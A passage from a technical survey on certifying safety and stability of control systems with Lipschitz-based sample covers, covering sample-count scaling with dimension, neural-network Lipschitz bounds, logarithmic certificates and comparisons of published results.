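The algorithm of Croci and colleagues also handles noisy function values, such as averages of random simulations. It measures error as the expected volume of the states whose sign it gets wrong. A small error of this kind is weaker than a certificate, because the misclassified volume can still include unsafe states labelled safe. With exact function values and an interpolation error of order h², their bounds on the computational work needed to reach a volume error of η are of order η^(−(n−1)/2) with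 refinement and η^(−n/2) without. The ratio between these bounds grows tenfold when η is made 100 times smaller. They tested the noisy version on functions of two and three variables and on the failure of an elastic beam with two design parameters, and the measured work grew at the predicted rates.

In their work on level sets, Bachoc and colleagues require the stricter guarantee that |V| is at most m at every returned state. Meeting it takes on the order of (1/m)^n samples in the worst case, no better than a uniform grid. The hardest functions stay so close to zero over much of the region that the algorithm can discard few cells early.

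For easier functions, their analysis depends on how many points, all more than r apart, fit in the band |V| ≤ r. If this number grows no faster than (1/r)^D as r shrinks, their halving algorithm needs on the order of (1/m)^D queries for a Lipschitz V. The exponent D lies between n − 1 and n when V takes both signs. It is n − 1 if V crosses zero at a steady slope. If V grows only as the square of the distance from the boundary, the band is about √r thick and D is n − ½, so refinement reduces the number of queries by a factor of about √(1/m) instead of 1/m. The lower limit holds because, by another of their theorems, the surface where a continuous function crosses a level strictly between its minimum and maximum is at least (n − 1)-dimensional.

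Smoothness and refinement independently reduce the number of samples needed. When the gradient is also Lipschitz, Bachoc and colleagues interpolate between the corner values of each cell, which lowers the worst-case exponent from n to n/2. If −V is also convex, which makes the safe set convex, the exponent is (n − 1)/2. They prove that no deterministic method can improve on that rate for convex functions whose level set stays away from the cube's faces. The constants in the upper bounds again depend exponentially on n.

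The exponent can fall below n − 1 only if the target region avoids most of the boundary. For example, V(x) = m + ‖x‖ with L = 2 comes close to zero at a single state. The shell between t and 2t now has a volume proportional to t^n, so every shell needs about the same number of cells, and the total grows only with log(1/m). Engineers usually want a region that reaches the edge of the safe set on all sides, and for such a region the exponent does not fall below n − 1.

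### What experiments have measured

Early measurements were mixed. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) trained a network W whose value has to fall on average at every step, despite random disturbances, until the system reaches a target set. Their verifier checked at each grid point that the expected fall exceeded τK, where τ is the covering radius in the 1-norm (which they call the mesh) and K is the same product of Lipschitz constants that Berkenkamp and colleagues used.

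They added two kinds of refinement. Scheduled refinement multiplied the mesh of the whole grid by 0.2 after four failed rounds of training and checking. On-demand refinement started when W fell on average at every grid point but by too little at some. It re-checked only the failing cells, with a mesh ten times finer, and stopped as soon as a smaller cell failed. An appendix compares runs with and without on-demand refinement on two systems with n = 2.

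| System | On-demand refinement | Rounds | Mesh of the main grid | Total runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | no | 4 | 0.002 | 559 s |
| Linear system with limited control | yes | 4 | 0.01 | 3,007 s |
| Inverted pendulum | no | 5 | 0.002 | 2,020 s |
| Inverted pendulum | yes | 2 | 0.01 | 176 s |

On-demand refinement made the pendulum run 11 times faster and the run on the other system 5 times slower. Lechner and colleagues concluded that they couldn't say in general whether it helps, and their main results give the faster setting for each system. The runtimes include training as well as the time spent on the cover. With refinement, the pendulum run needed three fewer rounds, and a mesh of 0.01 gives about 25 times fewer points in the main grid than a mesh of 0.002. The refinement was also crude, since it was an all-or-nothing step that created about a hundred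 new cells for each failing one.

In later work, Badings and colleagues found that training a network to pass on a coarse mesh is harder but makes verification quicker. They therefore start training with a coarse mesh and multiply the mesh size by 0.8 after every round, which makes the certificate easier to learn but slower to verify.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete give a cleaner measurement, because they hold the function fixed and count samples. They verify a barrier function B for a system that moves in discrete time steps, where f(x) is the state that follows x under a given policy. (Their paper works with h = −B, hence the subscript in L_h below.) They want to prove that

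B(f(x)) ≥ (1 − ᾱ)·B(x)

at every state with B(x) ≥ 0, for a number ᾱ between 0 and 1. B then loses at most a fraction ᾱ of its value per step and can never become negative.

At the sampled states they check a stronger condition, B(f(x)) ≥ (1 − α)·B(x) + δ, where α ≤ ᾱ and δ ≥ 0 is an extra margin. They divide the set into layers by the value of B and write |γ_i| for the smallest value in layer i. A sample in that layer satisfies the weaker condition with a slack of at least

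δ + (ᾱ − α)·B(x) ≥ δ + (ᾱ − α)|γ_i|.

If L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of B and f, then B(f(x)) changes by at most L_hL_f per unit of distance and (1 − ᾱ)·B(x) by at most (1 − ᾱ)L_h. Dividing the slack by the sum of the two gives the covering radius that is small enough for layer i:

ε_i ≤ (δ + (ᾱ − α)|γ_i|) / (L_hL_f + (1 − ᾱ)L_h).

This applies the covering argument to one layer at a time. The radius grows with |γ_i| because B can safely fall further in one step from a state deep inside the set. If ᾱ = α, the second term vanishes and every layer needs the same radius, so the saving comes entirely from proving a weaker decay condition than the samples satisfy. With ᾱ = 1, the engineer proves only that the next state is still in the set, which is all that safety requires.

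On their two-dimensional test system, α = 0.2, L_f ≈ 1.43 and L_h ≈ 1.69, and B reaches about 1.0 in the middle of the ring-shaped set. For ᾱ = 0.4, the covering radius grows from 0.0034 in the outermost layer (the value mentioned earlier) to as much as 0.06 in the innermost.

| ᾱ | Samples with one radius | Layers | Samples with layers | Saving | Verification time with layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
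| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 10-fold | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 16-fold | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 19-fold | 5.7 s |

The saving increases with ᾱ because the slack then rises faster towards the interior. The margin δ, which appears to be 0.01 here, limits the saving. Where B is below δ/(ᾱ − α), the radius is less than twice its minimum, so layering saves few samples. This band extends up to B = 0.05 for ᾱ = 0.4 and 0.017 for ᾱ = 0.8. More layers also take more time, because the program draws points from a simpler region and discards those outside the current layer.

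Two details weaken the certificate. The sample counts come from applying the probabilistic bound described earlier to each layer separately, so the guaranteed confidence that all q layers hold is only (1 − θ)^q. With θ = 5% and 32 layers, that is 19%. Raising it to 95% would nearly double the samples in each layer and cut the saving from 10-fold to about 5-fold. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also estimate L_f as the largest ratio over sampled pairs of states, and this estimate can be too small for a valid proof.

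## How do the Lipschitz constant and the safety margin change the sample count?

The sample count depends on the Lipschitz constant L and the margin m only through their ratio, and is proportional to (L/m)^n in n dimensions. Using a valid constant that is three times larger than necessary multiplies the count by 9 in two dimensions, by 729 in six and by about 531,000 in twelve. A tighter constant or a larger margin therefore reduces the count by a larger factor in higher dimensions.

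Multiplying V by a number doesn't help, because it changes L and m by the same factor. The same goes for the signed distance l from which V is built, since doubling l doubles V at every state. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, prove that for a common discounted value function

L_V ≤ L_l · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)},

where L_l and L_f are the constants of l and the dynamics, γ is the discount factor, and γL_f must be below 1. The bound is proportional to L_l, so a flatter l gives a flatter V but also smaller margins.

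Changing the shape of V, however, can reduce the sample count. Suppose V is a classifier that rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.01 at the edge of the safe set and is level elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 200, so a sample 0.5 inside the set, where V = 1, certifies a ball of radius 0.005. A signed distance function with the same sign as V everywhere has constant 1 and value 0.5 at that sample, so it certifies a radius of 0.5. Nakamura and colleagues train classifiers of this kind on camera images that people have labelled as safe or failed, and they penalize steep gradients during training. They added the penalty to make control smoother, but it would also let a cover use fewer samples.

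### Bounding the constant of a neural network

The simplest valid bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, lists the constants of the usual activation functions: 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Compared with ReLU, three hidden layers of GELU units raise the bound by a factor of 1.13³ ≈ 1.44, so certification in six dimensions needs about nine times as many samples.

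The product is usually far too large, because it assumes that each layer receives exactly the change that it amplifies most. Badings and colleagues reduce it in two ways, which they illustrate on a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

They use the 1-norm, in which a matrix's norm is its largest column sum of absolute entries. The first layer has column sums of 4 + 1 = 5 and 1 + 1 = 2, and the second layer has norm 2, so the product bound is 5 · 2 = 10. This bound doubles the changes in both hidden units, although the output layer doubles only the second unit's.

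*Weighted norms* correct that. They count a change in the first hidden unit at half weight because it affects the output half as much as a change in the second. The first layer's column sums become ½·4 + 1 = 3 and ½·1 + 1 = 1.5, and the bound drops to 3 · 2 = 6. The algorithm finds the best weights in a single pass from the output back to the input. For a network with one output, this gives the same bound as replacing every network weight with its absolute value, multiplying the matrices, and taking the largest entry. Here the product is (6, 3).

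The bound of 6 still doesn't account for signs. Raising x₁ pushes the first hidden unit up and the second one down, so the two effects partly cancel when both units are active. The method of *averaged activations* accounts for this by splitting ReLU(z) into ½z + ½|z|. The linear half reduces the network to a single matrix, (2, 1), whose constant is 2, while the bound for the absolute-value half is still 6. Averaging the two gives a bound of 4.

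| Method | Bound for the toy network | Extra samples from the same overestimate in six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 10 | 244-fold |
| Weighted norms only | 6 | 11-fold |
| Averaged activations only | 6 | 11-fold |
| Both | 4 | none |

The last bound is exact, because f rises by 4 per unit of x₁ wherever only the first hidden unit is active. Bounds for larger networks are rarely exact. For a network with three hidden layers, as in the experiments of Badings and colleagues, the formula averages eight terms, one for each way of choosing the linear or absolute-value half in each layer.

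A certificate for slack also needs constants for the dynamics and the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues bound the change in the next state by L_f(1 + L_π), with a single L_f for states and controls. Badings and colleagues use a separate constant for each, which gives L_{f,x} + L_{f,u}·L_π. In their collision-avoidance task, L_{f,x} = 3, L_{f,u} = 0.2, and the bound on L_π for one set of trained policies averages 5.25. The separated formula gives about 4, while the joint one gives 3 · 6.25 ≈ 19. Even with n = 2, separating the constants reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 21.

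### Bounds that hold only inside a cell

To accept a cell, the verifier only needs a Lipschitz constant that is valid inside that cell. In the toy network, both hidden units are active whenever x₂ lies between x₁ and 4x₁. Within that wedge, f is linear with slopes 2 and 1, so its constant is 2 instead of 4. In the wedge where neither unit is active, f is zero, so its constant is also zero.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes such local constants for deep networks in the Euclidean norm. The algorithm works forward through the layers and bounds the inputs each unit can receive when the network's input lies in the region. This narrows the range of slopes the unit's activation function can have, which tightens the bound for the next layer. The result is always a strict upper bound on the local constant, and in experiments on small regions it approached the norm of the network's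 matrix of partial derivatives at the region's centre.

*Interval bounds* do not require the Lipschitz constant. The verifier uses the range of each coordinate in the cell to compute the range of each hidden unit, and then the range of the output. Badings and colleagues find these bounds generally tighter than Lipschitz ones. The table shows when this is true for the toy network, using two square cells that extend 0.1 from their centres along each axis. The network's value is 4 at both centres, and the Lipschitz column uses the true maximum slopes, 4 along x₁ and 2 along x₂.

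| Centre of the cell | True range of f | Interval bounds | Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), one unit active | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.4 to 4.6 |
| (1, 2), both units active | 3.7 to 4.3 | 3.1 to 4.9 | 3.4 to 4.6 |

Interval bounds are tighter where units are switched off, because those units contribute nothing. They are looser where active units partly cancel, because the method treats the units as independent. A verifier can compute both bounds and use the tighter one.

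Badings and colleagues bound the certificate's value in the current cell with intervals and its value after the next step with a Lipschitz constant. Using intervals for both would also require upper and lower approximations of the dynamics.

### What a tighter constant costs

No efficient method can find the exact Lipschitz constant of every network, unless P = NP. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Jordan and Dimakis showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that good approximations are also intractable under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for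 three-layer networks.

The difficulty also grows with the number of inputs. Under the same hypothesis, the 2025 paper rules out any algorithm that computes the exact constant in time s^o(n), where s is the network's size and n is the input dimension. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends hardness of this kind to networks with only positive output weights, in the Euclidean norm. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives a matching positive result for the related problem of proving that a network's outputs stay within given limits. Its algorithm, for networks with one hidden layer, runs in time polynomial in the number of units but exponential in the input dimension. Reading the weights avoids the black-box lower bound on samples, but in the worst case the computation can still grow exponentially with n.

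These are worst-case results, and for many networks useful bounds can be computed with a reasonable amount of computation. LipSDP, a well-known method for the Euclidean norm, solves one large convex optimisation problem for the whole network. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes its bounds as often tight, but the optimisation problem grows with the depth of the network. ECLipsE, the predecessor of Xu and Sivaranjani's local method, splits this problem into a sequence of small ones and gives bounds that are nearly as tight. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula, but its bounds are usually looser.

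Branch-and-bound methods can compute the exact Lipschitz constant if they run long enough. They divide the input space into parts and bound the slope on each. *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends one of them, LipBaB, to a wider class of piecewise linear networks and other norms. If stopped early, it still gives valid upper and lower bounds on the constant.

Badings and colleagues compared their method for bounding the Lipschitz constant with LipBaB on their trained networks. Their method took 0.2 seconds on the first call and 0.0002 seconds on later ones. LipBaB took half a second to give its first bound, which was on average 40% larger than theirs, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. For the pendulum certificates at the highest probability, their bound averaged 120. LipBaB, run for up to ten minutes, placed the constant between 67 and 81, so their bound was 1.5 to 1.8 times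 too large.

Spending ten minutes on a tighter constant isn't worthwhile in their setting, since one round of verification takes about 20 seconds and the networks change after each round. But their setting has n = 2, where the looser constant requires only two or three times as many samples. In six dimensions, a constant that loose would require 10 to 34 times as many, and computing a slow, tight bound for the final network could easily save more time than it takes.

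Estimating L from sampled slopes, as Mulagaleti and Del Prete did for the dynamics, takes much less computation, but it gives only a lower bound on L, which cannot support a sound certificate. Xu and Sivaranjani make the same point about slopes computed by automatic differentiation at individual inputs. The estimate is most likely to be too low in high dimensions. If V is steep only inside a box of side 0.1 in the six-dimensional unit cube, 10,000 random gradient evaluations miss the box with probability 99%. Reliably finding the steepest part of an unknown function takes about as many samples as the cover. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor makes an underestimate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

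### Why high probabilities demand large constants

Sometimes the property to be certified forces L to be large, however well the engineer bounds it. Badings and colleagues want to prove that a system with random noise reaches its target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. The standard certificate for this is a non-negative function W, with low values at safe states, that satisfies three conditions:

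- W is at most 1 at every starting state.
- W is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target, the expected value of W falls at every step, wherever W is below 1/(1 − ρ).

Since W starts at 1 or less and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1 − ρ) is at most 1 − ρ. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one coin, plays at unfavourable odds and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever holding a thousand coins.

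W therefore has to rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ) between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If the shortest distance between them is D, then

L_W ≥ (1/(1 − ρ) − 1)/D.

For ρ = 0.999999 and D = 1, the constant must be at least 999,999. No training method can produce a smaller one.

The remedy is to train a network U to represent the logarithm of W. It has to be at most 0 at the starting states and at least log(1/(1 − ρ)) at the unsafe ones, so the lower bound becomes

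L_U ≥ log(1/(1 − ρ))/D,

which is about 13.8 in the same example. The condition on the expected value becomes log E[exp(U(next state))] < U(x), and if U satisfies all three conditions, then exp(U) is a valid W.

Taking the logarithm, U = log W, helps in a way that multiplying W by a number cannot, because a logarithm compresses large values far more than small ones. W is steepest near the unsafe states, where it is around a million, but a check that uses one Lipschitz constant for W has to allow for that slope everywhere, even where W is around 1. In the logarithmic check, moving by a distance τ can raise U at the next state by at most τK, where K is its Lipschitz constant. This multiplies W at the next state by at most e^(τK), so the allowance is small where W is small.

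Badings and colleagues give an example with ρ = 0.9999 and a state where U = 5, so W ≈ 148. With K = 20 and τ = 0.001, the logarithmic check requires the expected next value of W to be below 145.5. The ordinary check must use the constant K/(1 − ρ) = 200,000, so it subtracts 200 from W and requires an expected value below −51.6, which is impossible because W is non-negative. To reach the threshold of 145.5, the ordinary check would need a mesh more than 60 times finer along each axis, or at least 3,600 times as many cells in two dimensions.

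The trained networks' constants are consistent with this analysis. Raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.999999 increases log(1/(1 − ρ)) by a factor of 8.6, and the computed bounds for the four two-dimensional tasks rose by factors between 2 and 11. With an ordinary W, the smallest possible constant would have risen by a factor of 250,000.

### How much did this help in practice?

Badings and colleagues tested the logarithm and the tighter constants separately and together. Each run had up to 30 minutes on a computer with a consumer graphics card. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds and counted that setting as a failure if three or more runs timed out. The table gives the highest probability each version certified and its average time at that probability.

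| System | n | Logarithm and tighter constants | Logarithm only | Tighter constants only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999%, 42 s | 99.9999%, 51 s | 99.99%, 545 s | 99.9%, 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999%, 175 s | 99%, 668 s | none | none |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 218 s | 90%, 191 s | 80%, 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 227 s | 99%, 391 s | 80%, 252 s |
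| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999%, 454 s | 99.9999%, 1,197 s | 90%, 1,208 s | none at 90% or above |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99%, 400 s | none | none | none |

The logarithm made the larger difference at high probabilities, as the theory predicts. The tighter constants mattered most on the harder layout and the planar robot, where the logarithm alone was not enough. Even the combined method failed on the planar robot at 99.9999%.

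A preliminary test on a drone with n = 4 certified probabilities up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only for five of the ten seeds.

The first grid needed more cells in higher dimensions, even though the initial mesh was coarser and the regions were smaller. The initial mesh τ was 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.04 in three and 0.06 in four, and each cell was 2τ/n wide in n dimensions. The two-dimensional linear system's region is three units across, so its first grid had 90,000 cells. The three-dimensional regions are two units across and started with about 420,000 cells. The four-dimensional drone's region is one unit across, and its first grid needed about 1.3 million cells. At τ = 0.01, it would have needed 1.6 billion.

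In these tests, the initial policy training already penalised large Lipschitz constants. A further experiment started from policies trained without that penalty, using four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Most of these runs also reached 99.9999% on the two-dimensional tasks, but some pendulum settings failed, and policies with more training tended to take longer to verify.

### Discounting shrinks the margin

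Discounting can make a value function Lipschitz, but it also reduces the margin. The discounted value function of Li and colleagues multiplies a reward collected after t steps by γ^t, so a state that needs t steps to reach the target has a value of at most γ^t times the largest reward. The Lipschitz constant they prove is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the constraints, and it does not shrink with γ.

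The highway simulation has n = 10, γ = 0.95 and a certification horizon of 30 steps. For a state that needs all 30, the factor is 0.95^30 ≈ 0.215, so the margin is at least 4.7 times smaller than the largest reward. The size of a uniform cover scales with the tenth power of this ratio, so this alone can increase it about 4.8 million-fold. With γ = 0.99 the increase would be only 20-fold, but the Lipschitz proof would then require L_f to be below 1.0101.

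γ also affects training. Li and colleagues found that a small γ made the learned sets too conservative, because numerical errors can be larger than the tiny values of states far from the target. A large γ can make the value function discontinuous and training unstable. They used 0.95 for both of their tasks.

γ can also increase the constant in Nakamura and colleagues' bound, which concerns a different form of discounting. With L_f = 1.05 and γ = 0.95, γL_f is 0.9975 and the bound on L_V is 20 times L_l. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces that factor to 1.8.

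Most of the loss in the highway example comes from using one constant for the whole region. Suppose a state reaches the target after t steps with reward R, and ignore disturbances and constraints for simplicity. Under the same controls, a start at distance d from that state has a reward of at least R − L_r·L_f^t·d after t steps, where L_r is the reward's Lipschitz constant. Every start within R/(L_r·L_f^t) of the state therefore succeeds, and this radius does not depend on γ. It is larger than the radius γ^t·R/L_r that a cover of the discounted value would allow, because L_f has to be below 1/γ. The rollout certificates of Li and colleagues use this kind of bound, so discounting does not reduce their margin.

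### Stretching the cells

The slope bounds Lᵢ that guide the choice of which axis to split can also set the shape of the cells from the start. A cell with half-widths ηᵢ passes when L₁η₁ + … + L_nη_n is below the value at its centre. For a margin m, the largest such cell by volume spends an equal share of the margin on each axis:

ηᵢ = m/(nLᵢ).

The cell is therefore long in directions where V is nearly flat and short in directions where V is steep. Compared with the best cubes under the same condition, stretching divides the sample count by (A/G)^n, where A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the constants. If all the constants are equal, stretching does not reduce the count.

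Suppose the domain is the six-dimensional unit cube, the margin is just above 0.1, and V has a slope of at most 1 along two axes and at most 0.1 along the other four.

| Cells | Cells per axis | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, using only the largest slope, 1 | 30 | 729 million |
| Cubes, using all six slopes | 12 | 3 million |
| Stretched cells | 30 on two axes, 3 on four | 72,900 |

If V did not depend on the last four coordinates, one cell could span each of those axes, and 100 cells would be enough. Such coordinates do not add to the exponent, but a coordinate with a small positive slope does unless one cell can span its whole range.

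The weighted norms of Badings and colleagues provide these constants without extra computation, because the final step of their algorithm assigns a weight to each input. In the toy network, the weights are 1 and ½, so the bound of 4 becomes 4 along x₁ and 2 along x₂, and both values are exact. Their verifier still uses cells that are equally wide along every axis. For this network, cells twice as wide along x₂ would halve the number of cells compared with cubes based on the single constant 4.

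Stretching along the axes cannot take advantage of every flat direction. The function V = x₁ + x₂ is constant along one diagonal, but its slopes along the two axes are equal, so the engineer would first have to rotate the coordinates. A slack condition also requires separate constants for the dynamics, one for the effect of each current coordinate on each next-state coordinate, because one step may turn a flat direction of the certificate into a steep one. When the policy is a network, Xu and Sivaranjani's method can provide the network's part of these constants, since it can bound the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs.

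## At what state dimension do Lipschitz covers stop being feasible?

The highest state dimension at which a Lipschitz cover is feasible depends on how many samples the engineer can use and how many points each axis needs. A trillion samples are enough for 17 dimensions when the margin is large relative to the Lipschitz constant, but for only four when it is small. Most of the complete covers compared below are in two or three dimensions.

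### The largest dimension for a given budget

A max-norm grid has about R^n points, where R = aL/2m is the number of points per axis. An engineer who can afford N evaluations can therefore cover at most

n = log N / log R

dimensions, rounded down. The table gives this limit for three values of R, and the time that N evaluations take at two speeds.

| Budget N | Time at 100 million per second | Time at 10 per second | Largest n, R = 5 | Largest n, R = 50 | Largest n, R = 500 |
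|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.01 s | 28 hours | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 10^9 | 10 s | 3.2 years | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 10^12 | 2.8 hours | 3,200 years | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| 10^15 | 116 days | 3.2 million years | 21 | 8 | 5 |

A graphics card can reach roughly the faster speed when each evaluation is one pass through a small neural network. The certificates of Badings and colleagues have three hidden layers of 128 units, so one pass takes about 66,000 arithmetic operations. A card that sustains ten trillion operations per second could do about 150 million passes per second. Li and colleagues certify balls by simulation at the slower speed.

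A thousand times more computing power adds four or five dimensions at R = 5, but only one or two at R = 50 and one at R = 500. Reducing R helps far more. Cutting it from 50 to 5 raises the limit for a trillion samples from 7 dimensions to 17. Reaching 17 dimensions with R = 50 would take almost 10^29 samples.

These limits assume that L is a max-norm constant. If L is a Euclidean constant, each axis needs √n times as many samples, which lowers the limits for a trillion samples from 17, 7 and 4 to 9, 5 and 4. Adaptive refinement can raise a limit by about one dimension because it replaces the exponent n with n − 1.

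Solving the formula for the margin shows how large it must be for a given number of samples. The product aL is the most that V could change across the cube. With a trillion samples, the margin must exceed 0.5% of aL in 6 dimensions, 5% in 12 and 25% in 39. From 40 dimensions onwards, a trillion samples are too few for two points per axis, so a uniform cover works only if one sample at the centre certifies the whole cube.

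Real certificates often need large values of R. Badings and colleagues started with grids of 300 cells per axis in two dimensions, 75 in three and about 33 in four. An ordinary grid would need about 1,000 points per axis at the smallest radius that Mulagaleti and Del Prete used. A trillion samples are enough for up to four dimensions at 1,000 points per axis, or up to seven at 33.

### When memory is the limit

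A plain cover needs little memory because the program can check each cell independently, record whether it passed and move on. Memory becomes a limit when the cells depend on each other, as in the value iteration of Tabbara and colleagues, where the bound for each cell uses the bounds for its successors.

A trillion four-byte numbers take up four terabytes, but the computer that Badings and colleagues used has 512 gigabytes of memory, enough for 128 billion. At R = 50, a six-dimensional grid would fit but a seven-dimensional one would not, even though the processor could process the larger grid in a few hours.

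### A certificate on a triangular mesh

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, build a barrier function B directly on the sampled states. The samples become the corners of a triangular mesh, and B is linear on each triangle. (In n dimensions, the triangles become *simplices*, which have n + 1 corners.) Let f(x) be the measured next state after x. At every corner x of triangle i, their method requires

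B(f(x)) > κᵢ·B(x) + b·L·cᵢ,

where b bounds the slope of B, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, cᵢ is the diameter of the triangle, and the optimiser chooses a number κᵢ ≥ 0 for each triangle. The last term allows for the difference between the corners and the interior, so B(f(x)) ≥ κᵢ·B(x) holds throughout the triangle. If B(x) is zero or more, the next value is too, and the system stays in the safe set. Where B is negative, a large κᵢ makes the condition easy to satisfy, which is reasonable because the certificate claims nothing about those states.

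Each triangle has its own diameter, so the samples need to be dense only where the condition is hard to meet. Strong and colleagues present this as an advantage over ε-nets, which they say need dense samples everywhere. That is true of uniform covers, but adaptive refinement also uses larger cells where the condition is easier to meet. Their method also requires every state on the edge of the safe set to move far enough inside that B exceeds b·L·cᵢ, so it cannot certify a set whose boundary states stay on the boundary.

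They tested it on three systems with n = 2:

- For a linear system without control, 441 states on a grid were enough. The optimiser found a valid barrier function after 34 iterations and spent another 9,966 enlarging the safe set.
- For a nonlinear system, they used 10,201 states. The optimiser needed 12 iterations to find a valid function and 66 more to enlarge the set.
- For a linear system with control, they tried 21 inputs at each of 441 states, which gave 9,261 transitions. The optimiser took 10 iterations to find a valid function and ran 13 more.

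Each iteration typically took between 1 and 110 seconds, so the first run probably lasted almost three hours or longer. A further test on the first system started with a coarse grid and added samples where the optimiser needed them. This run used 453 samples, slightly more than the uniform grid, even though it placed most of them near the edge of the safe set.

Strong and colleagues report that Delaunay triangulation, the usual way to build a mesh, becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, though recent programs can handle up to 17. The number of simplices also grows faster than the number of grid points, because the standard way of dividing an n-dimensional cube produces n! simplices. The linear example has 20 intervals per axis, which gives 400 squares and 800 triangles. The same resolution in six dimensions would give 64 million cubes and 46 billion simplices. The optimiser has to handle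 the conditions on all of these simplices in a single problem, rather than one at a time as a plain cover would.

### Published certificates for whole regions

The next table compares certificates that apply to every state in a region except, in some cases, a small zone around the rest state. The times for Badings and colleagues include training the certificate.

| Source | System | n | Cells or samples | Time | Result |
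|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | Nonlinear test system | 2 | 10,201 samples | 78 iterations, each up to about 110 s | Certified a safe set |
| Tan and Dimarogonas | Region between two ellipses | 2 | 4,869 squares in the second of three rounds | 169 s | Certified the region |
| Mulagaleti and Del Prete | Ring-shaped safe set | 2 | 111,581 to 273,676 samples | 6 to 15 s | Certified the set with a stated confidence |
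| Badings and colleagues | Linear system | 2 | 90,000 cells in the first grid | 42 s | Certified 99.9999% |
| Siegelmann and colleagues | Random quadratic systems | 3 | 130 cubes in the first grid | 50 to 131 s | Certified a rate of decay |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Dubins car | 3 | Cells 0.05 wide | 2,529 s | Mapped the region, with some cells unclassified |
| Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator | 3 | About 420,000 cells in the first grid | 454 s | Certified 99.9999% |
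| Badings and colleagues | Drone | 4 | About 1.3 million cells in the first grid | Up to 90 minutes | Certified 99.99% for 5 of 10 seeds |

Siegelmann and colleagues also applied their search for stable regions to coupled oscillators with up to six state dimensions, although a strict proof may need further passes over the cells. Covers in higher dimensions may well exist. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates that checking a Lyapunov function on a uniform grid is practical only up to about six to eight dimensions. The budget formula gives a similar limit for a trillion samples, which allow 100 points per axis in six dimensions and 31 in eight.

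The same review reports neural certificates in 50 to 100 dimensions, but learning a certificate takes far fewer samples than covering the region. Dawson and colleagues trained a barrier function for a spacecraft with n = 6 on 100,000 sampled states. The spacecraft had to stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from its target. In six dimensions, 100,000 points give fewer than seven per axis, so on a regular grid neighbouring positions would be at least 0.44 units apart. The forbidden zone around the target, with a radius of 0.25, could fit between them. The points do not come close to covering the region, but a network can still learn a useful function by generalising from them.

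Verifiers that use more than sampled values have also handled systems of higher dimension than most of the covers in the table. FOSSIL, for example, gives the formulas of the system and the network to a symbolic solver. In the experiments of *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), FOSSIL produced a valid barrier function in 7 of 10 runs on a six-dimensional system and in 8 of 10 on an eight-dimensional one.

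### Certifying a twelve-dimensional drone race

Li and colleagues report experiments that seem to contradict these limits. They certified starting states for a drone race with n = 12 and a highway manoeuvre with n = 10, at a rate of ten certificates per second. Each certificate holds for every state in a ball and every disturbance within a stated bound.

The sampled quantity is a lower bound on a discounted reach-avoid value. Let r be positive inside the target and c positive at permitted states. For a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the score for reaching the target at time t is

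min{γ^t·r(x_t), minimum over τ ≤ t of γ^τ·c(x_τ)},

which is positive only if the system is in the target at time t and has respected the constraints until then. The value V_γ(x) is the best such score over all times t that a policy can achieve from x against the worst disturbances. Multiplying by a power of γ doesn't change a number's sign, so in theory every γ between 0 and 1 gives the same set of safe starting states. Discounting also gives the equation for V_γ a single solution.

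Li and colleagues trained one network to choose the controls and another to choose harmful disturbances, along with an estimate of V_γ. The certificate uses only the control network. From a sampled state, the program simulates T steps without disturbances and records the states x̄_t and the controls. Let ρ_t be the bound given earlier on how far a disturbed trajectory from anywhere in the ball can be from x̄_t under the same controls. If L_r and L_c are the Lipschitz constants of r and c, then V_γ throughout the ball is at least

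max over t ≤ T of min{γ^t·(r(x̄_t) − L_r·ρ_t), minimum over τ ≤ t of γ^τ·(c(x̄_τ) − L_c·ρ_τ)}.

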